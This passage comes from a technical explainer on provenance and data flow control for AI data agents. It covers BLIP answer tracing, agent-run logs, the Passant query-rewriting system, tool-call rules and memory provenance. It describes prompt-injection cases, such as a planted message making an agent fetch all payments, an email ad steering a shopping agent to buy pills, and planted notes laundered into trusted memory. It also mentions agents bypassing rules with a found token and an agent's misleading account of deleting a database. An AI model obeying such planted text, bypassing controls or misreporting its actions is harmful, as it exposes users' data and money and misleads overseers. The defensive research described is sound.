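2. It asks the question again using only the top block, then the top two, and so on until the answer matches the original. If about eight blocks aren't enough, it switches to a binary search, which needs fewer attempts when the relevant text is spread widely.
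3. It removes sentences from what remains, starting at the end: first one, then two, then four, for as long as the answer holds. When the answer changes, it puts the last group back and returns to removing one at a time.
4. It repeats the third step until it can't remove any single sentence.

Removing sentences one at a time from a whole document would be far too slow. On scientific papers averaging 9,000 tokens, it took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as answering the question. BLIP needs a few seconds, as these results with GPT-4o-mini show:

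| Source | Share of text kept | Cost, relative to answering the question | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 3.3% | 1.3 | 8.0 s |
| Wikipedia | 4.6% | 1.1 | 8.3 s |
| Wikipedia, mostly multi-step questions | 7.9% | 1.1 | 4.0 s |
| Legal contracts | 2.8% | 1.4 | 9.8 s |
| Medical research | 11.3% | 1.2 | 4.2 s |

The search comes on top of the original question, so a traced answer costs a little over twice as much as an untraced one.

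Lin and colleagues report 100 per cent accuracy, but this follows from the method. BLIP accepts a selection only after the model has reproduced the answer from it, and accuracy is the share of selections that pass the same test. The test can also be wrong, because another model judges whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. In a separate check, such judges were right about 94 per cent of the time.

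A better test used two sets of tables, about films and restaurants, where the benchmark supplies the rows that each answer depends on. BLIP found exactly those rows for 96 to 100 per cent of the questions, compared with 58 to 83 per cent when a model listed the rows itself. This is a strong result for lookup questions, such as one about restaurants where a single row was the whole answer, but tracing a total is harder.

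BLIP's definition doesn't suit many questions people ask data agents. Lin and colleagues give the example of averaging the numbers 1 to 5. BLIP could return the number 3 alone as the provenance, because it has the same average. Similarly, when the manager asks which region paid most, a model that saw only Diaz's payment would presumably still answer East, but that row doesn't show that East paid more than South. For questions that depend on precise conditions, Lin and colleagues recommend having the model write SQL and using ordinary database provenance. They leave combining the two methods to future work, but a data agent that runs a query and then has a model interpret the result would need that combination.

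A selection can also be enough to produce the answer without being a good reason for it. For example, a model asked when a scientific paper came out might find the right year in the reference list, attached to a different paper. BLIP can look for several separate selections for a person to choose between. Finding up to five raised the relative cost from about 1.3 to 1.8.

In a very small test, eight people tried BLIP on four documents. They rated its selections 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, against 3.1 for passages found by similarity search. They judged that BLIP's selections contained the right amount of information 82 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for the search passages. One of their complaints was that a selection named a "reporting officer" as involved without making it clear whether he had used force.

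### Rows that agents write for each other

Suppose the agent saves its faulty totals in a new table called `region_totals`, and a second agent reads South's 1,400 from it a week later. The figure's where-provenance correctly identifies the one cell it came from, but this doesn't help find the double count, because the trail stops at the first agent's write. If two more reports rely on the same cell, they will appear to confirm each other.

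Buneman and colleagues observed in 2001 that people typically lose provenance when they copy or transform a database. An agent can copy or transform data many times in an afternoon. To preserve provenance, each row an agent writes would need a link to the run that produced it, including the query, the snapshot and the tool call. The second agent, or a person checking it, could then trace the 1,400 back to $p_1 c_1 + p_1 c_2 + p_2 c_3$.

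The firm also needs to know which user made each request. The database's log doesn't show this when the agent uses a shared service account, so the host program would have to attach the user's identity and a request ID to each query and write. Even then, the user named in the log may not have wanted the query. For example, the log will name the manager if Baker's planted message makes the agent fetch everyone's payments while it is working for the manager.

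### What records of agent runs contain

A full account of an answer therefore needs a record of the agent's run as well as the database's provenance. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on such records, all but five of them from 2023 or later, and sorted the possible links into four groups. Applied to the manager's request, they look like this:

| Kind of link | Example | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
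| Procedure | The query returned 1,200, and the script used it | The host program logs it |
| Derivation | 38.7 per cent came from 1,200 and 3,100 | Check that one is a transformation of the other |
| Cause | East's total led the agent to fetch Chen's and Diaz's addresses | Usually, rerun the agent with a different total |
| Support | The totals justify the claim that East paid most | A person or a model judges |

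Database provenance misses the causal links. The provenance of Chen's email address includes Chen's payment and contact details but nothing about Adams. Yet the agent looked up East only because its total was higher than South's. If Adams had paid 700 instead of 400, South would have led with 1,300 and the agent would have fetched other people's addresses. The polynomials can't capture this because setting a label to 0 changes the data but keeps the query fixed, while a change in the data may also make the agent write a different query.

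Wang and colleagues argue that a developer with a limited budget should log each step, but not every token, and spend the rest on making runs replayable and on a consistent procedure for judging whether the evidence supports an answer. This seems right for data agents, where replaying a run also requires a snapshot of the database from the time of that run. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for logs and replay, as the Replit agent's account of deleting a database showed.

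PROV-AGENT, one of the systems in the survey, adapts the World Wide Web Consortium's general provenance standard, which describes data, activities and whoever is responsible for them. It adds the prompts, responses, decisions and tool interactions of an agent's workflow. A record like this could connect the manager's question to the query and the query to the report. To trace the report back to the payments, it would also have to link each query to the database snapshot it ran on and the rows its result came from.

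Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as checking claims, finding faults and blocking unsafe actions. None of the benchmarks in the survey's catalogue tests the complete chain from sources to final answer. The descriptions of the logging and provenance systems don't mention signatures or other protection against later changes to a trace. Without such protection, an auditor would have to trust whoever holds the log. At a minimum, an agent that can write to a firm's database shouldn't be able to edit the record of its own actions.

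These gaps may be smaller than they appear. Wang and colleagues started from fifteen chosen works and followed citations, so they could have missed systems. They also had no independent second reviewer. Seventeen of the 71 works are preprints without peer review, concentrated in the areas where the survey finds the largest gaps.

More complete records would also create a privacy problem. A trace detailed enough to reproduce the manager's answer would contain Chen's and Diaz's addresses and let a reader find every payment behind the totals. The firm would have to restrict access to the trace as strictly as access to the tables.

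## Enforcing rules on where data may go

Provenance can show which records an answer came from, but the agent may already have sent the report or filed the tax return by the time anyone reads the trace. In December 2025, a group at Columbia University proposed data flow control, which uses provenance to enforce rules while each query runs. People write these rules to limit which input records may contribute to which outputs. The group described a fuller system, Passant, in June 2026. Nearly all the evidence on data flow control comes from the group's own papers.

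### What existing controls cannot express

Summers (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, uses the example of an agent that prepares tax returns. It reads its users' credit-card receipts from one table, decides which count as business expenses, and writes those to another table. Three rules apply:

- The agent may release receipts only in totals that cover more than one user.
- Every expense must come from a real receipt.
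- A user may deduct at most half the cost of a meal, a limit in American federal tax law.

Access control only determines whether the agent can read the receipts. The agent needs to read them for its work, and the access rules don't make it add them together before reporting them.

Integrity constraints are conditions on the rows that a table may store. They could reject an expense with a negative amount, or one whose receipt number doesn't exist. But they look only at the stored values. If an expense is a total for the month, nothing in the row shows which receipts went into it. They also don't apply to a report that the agent returns without storing. (Triggers, small programs that a database runs on each write, can check more, but Summers considers them hard to combine and maintain.)

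An audit log with full provenance would contain the missing information, but somebody would discover the violation only after it had happened.

The original proposal, *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025), gives an example where controlling access to data isn't enough. American schools must publish test scores separately for groups such as ethnic minorities, so an analyst who is allowed to read the scores could still break the law by averaging across groups. Its prototype, FlowGuard, could cancel any query that combined students of different ethnicities in one figure.

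The same paper treats prompt injection as a forbidden flow of unchecked rows into a model's prompt. A rule could remove such rows from every query result. In the small firm, this would keep Baker's planted message away from the agent, but it would also prevent the agent from summarising any customer's message until something had checked it.

### The parts of a rule

In Passant's policy language, the rule on meals looks roughly like this:

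```
SOURCE receipts
SINK expenses
CONSTRAINT expenses.share <= 0.5
        OR receipts.category <> 'Meal'
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

The source is the table whose records the rule covers, and the sink is the table the query writes to. This rule therefore applies only when a query uses receipts to write expenses. A rule without a sink applies to any result that comes from its source. The constraint is a condition that every output row must meet, and it can refer to the new row and to the records that contributed to it. Here `share` is the part of the cost the agent wants to deduct.

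The last line determines what happens to a row that breaks the rule. `REMOVE` drops the row, and `KILL` cancels the whole query. Whoever writes the rule can also supply a function that corrects the row or reports it to someone.

A rule can also read other tables. For example, the privacy rule checks the database's list of users to exempt an administrator.

The meal rule doesn't apply if the agent invents a dinner and writes it straight into `expenses`, because that query never touches `receipts`. Summers therefore has a second rule, which makes `receipts` a required source for `expenses` and cancels any write that doesn't come from a receipt with the same id.

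Even together, the two rules can allow too large a deduction. The agent could copy the id of a real 200-dollar dinner, enter the cost as 400 dollars and claim half of it. The id would match and the share would be 0.5, but the user would deduct the full 200 dollars. Also requiring the two costs to match would prevent this. Summers lists mixed-up columns among the mistakes that rules can prevent, but the example rule compares only the ids.

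### A dinner claimed in full

Suppose the receipts include a dinner for 200 dollars, in the category "Meal", and a taxi ride for 40 dollars, in the category "Travel". The agent runs this query, in which a function estimates how much of each purchase was for business:

```sql
INSERT INTO expenses (id, item, cost, share)
SELECT id, item, cost, estimate_share(item)
FROM receipts;
```

The function returns 1.0 for both, so the agent is about to claim the whole dinner. Passant sits between the agent and the database and rewrites the query before it runs. In simplified form, the result is:

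```sql
INSERT INTO expenses (id, item, cost, share)
SELECT id, item, cost, share
FROM (
  SELECT id, item, cost, category,
         estimate_share(item) AS share
  FROM receipts
) AS proposed
WHERE share <= 0.5 OR category <> 'Meal';
```

1. The inner query calculates the same rows as before, but also keeps each receipt's category, which the rule needs.
2. For the dinner, the share is more than 0.5 and the category is "Meal". Both halves of the condition are false, so the database doesn't insert the row.
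3. For the taxi, the share is also 1.0, but the category isn't "Meal", so the row goes in.
4. The outer query leaves the category out again, and `expenses` receives only the four columns that the agent asked for.

The rewritten query is ordinary SQL, so it runs on an unmodified database. It also involves no model, unless the rule itself calls one.

Removing the row means the user deducts nothing for the dinner, although they were entitled to deduct 100 dollars. The return is legal but wrong, and no error message appears. A rule that cancels the query, or a function that reduces the share to 0.5, would serve the user better.

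### Rules on totals

The dinner comes from a single receipt, so the rule needs to look at only one record. A total can come from millions. Suppose the firm decides that the intern may see a total only if at least two customers contributed to it. One way to enforce this is to have the database write out the provenance of every total and then count the customers in it. Passant has the database count them while it calculates the total:

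```sql
SELECT region, total
FROM (
  SELECT region, SUM(amount) AS total,
         COUNT(DISTINCT customer) AS customers
  FROM payments
  GROUP BY region
) AS checked
WHERE customers >= 2;
```

South and East each have two customers, so the intern receives their totals, 1,000 and 1,200. North has only one, Evans, so the query drops North. Each total had one extra number attached, however many payments it included, and the database never stored the list of contributing rows.

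When a query has joins or totals of totals, Passant carries partial counts or sums through each stage. This works for measures that a program can compute from partial results, such as counts, sums and maximums. For some other rules, Passant must use slower methods that reread the source tables.

The verdict must also not depend on how the database chooses to run the query. Most queries can run in several ways, and a part of the database called the optimiser picks one that it estimates to be fast. Take the join of Adams's payment, $p_1$, with Adams's two addresses, $c_1$ and $c_2$. If the database joins first and then merges the rows, the provenance is

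$$p_1 c_1 + p_1 c_2$$

If it merges the addresses first, the provenance is

$$p_1 (c_1 + c_2)$$

Both plans give the same result, but the first expression contains four labels and the second three. A rule that allowed at most three labels would block the query under the first plan and pass it under the second, and whoever writes the rule can't predict which plan the optimiser will pick on a given day. Passant's rules therefore always refer to the multiplied-out form, which is the same for both plans. Here it consists of the two products $p_1 c_1$ and $p_1 c_2$.

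### What enforcement costs

Summers tested Passant with the TPC-H benchmark's queries, leaving out those that involve operations such as negation. The main tests used DuckDB, a database engine that runs on a laptop, and compared Passant with two ways of storing provenance and checking it afterwards:

| Method | Extra running time |
|---|---|
| Passant's main rewrite | Under 10 per cent on every query but one |
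| A rewrite that adds full provenance to the result | 2,000 to 75,000 per cent on the two queries with the most derivations |
| A modified engine that records provenance | 300 to 700 per cent on two queries that reduce many rows to a few |

The exception for Passant was a query that checks only whether a matching row exists. A database can normally stop at the first match, but every method that tracks provenance has to find all the matches.

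Summers repeated the comparison with a smaller version of the data on five engines: DuckDB, Umbra, PostgreSQL, DataFusion and SQL Server. Passant's average overhead was about zero. Queries on Umbra ran faster with the rule than without it, which Summers calls surprising but doesn't explain.

The rule in these tests required the largest quantity among the contributing order lines to be at least 1, and every result met it. Summers chose a rule that removes nothing because removing rows saves work, so this should be the slow case. But the rule checks only one column of one table, and a rule that compares many columns would take longer. The results also don't cover questions such as which customers made no payment this year, because provenance has no agreed definition for negation.

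Passant's running time stayed constant even with a million rules, if they all came from one template. For example, each user of the tax service might choose how many people a total must cover before it may include their receipts. Passant then enforces only the strictest choice. This is fast, but if one user chooses 1,000 people, that minimum applies to every total from the table, including totals that don't use that user's receipts. Summers would like to support rules that apply only when a user's own data is involved, but notes that checking them can easily become computationally intractable.

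### Asking a model to check compliance

A developer could instead give a language model the query and the rule and ask whether the query complies. Ang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 13 TPC-H queries. They report that each check took 0.8 to 2.2 seconds and that the models' F1 score was only 0.4.

F1 combines two measures. Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged cases that really are violations. Recall, $R$, is the share of violations that the judge flags. Then

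$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A perfect judge scores 1. A score of 0.4 could mean that the judge catches 40 per cent of violations and is right in 40 per cent of its warnings. It could also come from a judge that flags every case when a quarter of them are violations, since precision is then 0.25 and recall is 1. Ang and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately, so it isn't clear whether the models mostly missed violations or gave false warnings.

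The comparison is unfair to models in general. The rules concerned the records behind each result, such as whether their average quantity was below 30, but the models were given only the query, the rule and the first 100 rows of the result. In the example of the firm, a model would be told that South paid 1,000 and have to decide whether the average payment was below 550. A human auditor couldn't decide that either without seeing the individual payments of 400 and 600. A model that could query the database for the average would probably do much better.

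Summers's other test supports this. It used 1,000 updates to records that may move only between certain states, such as an order going from "created" to "approved". About 30 per cent of the updates were forbidden. GPT-5.2, which was given a description of the permitted moves, and Passant both judged every update correctly, but Passant was about 100 times faster.

The score of 0.4 is therefore good evidence against trusting a model's judgment when it sees only a query and a sample of the results, but weak evidence about how well models judge compliance when they have the relevant data. Better arguments for checking rules in the database are that the check is fast enough to run on every query, gives the same result each time, and can't be made to approve a query by instructions planted in the data. A model that reads the result rows also reads any instructions an attacker has put there, and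 may follow them.

### Extending the rules to an agent's actions

Passant checks single queries, but an agent also sends emails, buys things and writes files. Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, published in September, apply the same kind of rule to every tool call. They give each tool one table for its inputs and one for its outputs, and treat a call as a request to insert a row into the input table. The rules apply before the tool runs. In one of their examples:

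1. A user asks an agent to buy the same shirt again. The agent finds the shirt in the order history and adds it to the cart.
2. The agent needs a verification code to check out, so it reads the latest emails. One is an advertisement that tells it to buy diet pills as well.
3. The agent tries to buy the pills. The call looks like any other purchase, but a rule requires the product to come from the matching row of the order history, and this one came from an email.
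4. The software blocks the call. It sends back the broken rule, an explanation, and the names of the tables from which the agent should take the product.
5. The agent tries again with a query that selects the product from those tables, and the software checks the new row and its provenance.

The feedback in step 4 made a large difference. Summers and colleagues varied it on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, coding and everyday tasks with planted instructions, using the open model Qwen3 235B:

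| Response to a broken rule | Change in task success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| End the task | −36.2 |
| Say only that the agent has violated a security policy | −10.5 |
| Explain the rule and name the permitted sources | +6.5 |

Attacks succeeded about 0 per cent of the time in all three versions, so the explanation helped the agent finish its work but did not make it safer. Agents broke rules often enough that ending the task at the first violation would make many of them useless.

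With full feedback, the agent completed 61 per cent of the tasks. Of the nine other defences in the comparison, six stopped most attacks but also many ordinary tasks. These six included CaMeL, the two-model design that Supabase recommends. The other three left the rates of task success and attack success close to those of an undefended agent.

Across four benchmarks and five open models, the rules reduced average attack success from 30–74 per cent to 0.2–14 per cent. Average task success rose by 12.7 points on AgentDojo, another benchmark of planted instructions, but one model, Kimi K2.5, completed fewer tasks there because some rules were too strict.

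These results depend on the rules as well as on tracking where data came from. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rules for each task, guided by examples that people had corrected and by long instructions on which tools to restrict. For a task that only involved buying a smart watch, those instructions called for blocking every bank transfer, a useful rule, but an ordinary permission that can be enforced without tracking data.

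Some of the rules also call a language model to check whether text contains instructions to the agent. They do this in AgentDyn, where the information an agent needs is often in the same document as the attack, so no source is fully trustworthy. The 0 per cent on that benchmark therefore depends partly on a model's judgement, much as the Lisbon group's 2023 guard does. The tests on AgentDyn and AgentDojo used only one form of attack text, so an attacker who studied the rules might succeed more often.

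### Memory that loses its source labels

An agent that saves notes can lose track of where they came from. Suppose Baker's planted message says that emails to customers in East should also go to an outside address. The agent summarises the day's work and saves the note "copy this address when writing to customers in East". A week later, the note looks like one of the manager's own preferences, and the agent follows it.

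In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked small open models to write helpful memories without tracking sources. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, the models presented outside content as the user's history or as an established procedure at least 95.8 per cent of the time. Filters that look for suspicious wording did not reliably catch this because the summaries no longer contained any.

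One proposed rule gives a summary no more authority than its least trusted source. The software records the source of each memory, and the model can't change that record. The agent may still use a memory from a web page to look something up, but it needs the user's confirmation before using that memory as grounds for making a purchase or sending an email.

In the tests, this check blocked every unauthorised high-risk action. This follows almost directly from the design, because the attacks were actions that no user had confirmed. The tests with faulty labels are more informative. With 20 per cent of labels missing, the system stayed safe but allowed only 81.4 per cent of legitimate actions. When Xu and colleagues forged 10 per cent of the confirmations, 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded.

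Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, also protect the records against tampering. Their system, MemLineage, signs every memory and stores a graph of which earlier memories influenced it, with a weight on each link. It refuses a sensitive action if strong links lead from the memory behind it back to an untrusted source. They set up six banking tasks from AgentDojo so that the model was easy to fool. All six attacks succeeded without the defence, and none succeeded with it. Signatures alone stopped none of the six, since an agent's summary of a planted message carries the agent's own valid signature. (In a more normal set-up, only one of the six attacks had worked on the undefended agent.)

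The weights are this system's weak point, because software has to estimate how much one text influenced another. Ouyang and Hou simulate a chain of summaries in which the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30 per cent at each step. If links below 0.3 count as weak, the untrusted label lasts for four steps but is lost at the fifth, where the weight is about 0.22. A lower threshold would preserve the label for longer but would probably also mark more harmless memories as untrusted.

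### What the rules can miss

People can easily make mistakes when writing these rules. Summers gives a second version of the meal rule for receipts with messy categories, in which a language model decides whether each receipt is for a meal. The printed condition is reversed, so it lets users claim any meal in full and limits everything else to half. Passant would enforce that rule as reliably as the correct one. Nobody has yet tested how well ordinary administrators write such rules, and Summers leaves this to later work.

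The rules also apply only to queries that go through Passant. If the agent finds a login that connects directly to the database, much as the PocketOS agent found a token, it can bypass the rules.

Once data leaves the database, it becomes uncertain which data an output was derived from. *Environment Steering can check that an account number in a payment also appears in a bill the agent has read, because the agent copied it. If the agent reads several finance records and writes that East is in trouble, there is no copied value to match. Ang and colleagues want the same rule to hold whether information passes through SQL, Python, a file or a prompt, but they describe this as a research goal.

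Rules that check each query separately don't stop differencing, which is subtracting one total from another to infer a hidden value. The intern's two totals, 3,100 and 2,200, both pass the two-customer rule. The group has left enforcement across several queries to future work.

Even a single query can reveal a payment. If the intern asks for the largest payment in the table, the database returns 900, which is what Evans paid. Under the rule, all five customers contributed to that result, because the database compared all five payments. The firm would need another rule that allows sums but not maximums, and a user could get around that with a sum that counts every other customer's payment as zero.

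Finally, rules on where data may go can still let a wrong answer through. If the receipt for the dinner has the category "Client event", the agent can claim the full 200 dollars. When an unnecessary join raises South's total to 1,400, the total still comes from two customers, so the rules let the intern see it. A rule that a total may count each payment only once would block that total. A rule of this kind would not help the agent that counted rows in `ActivityHistory`, because every row was real and the agent counted each one once.
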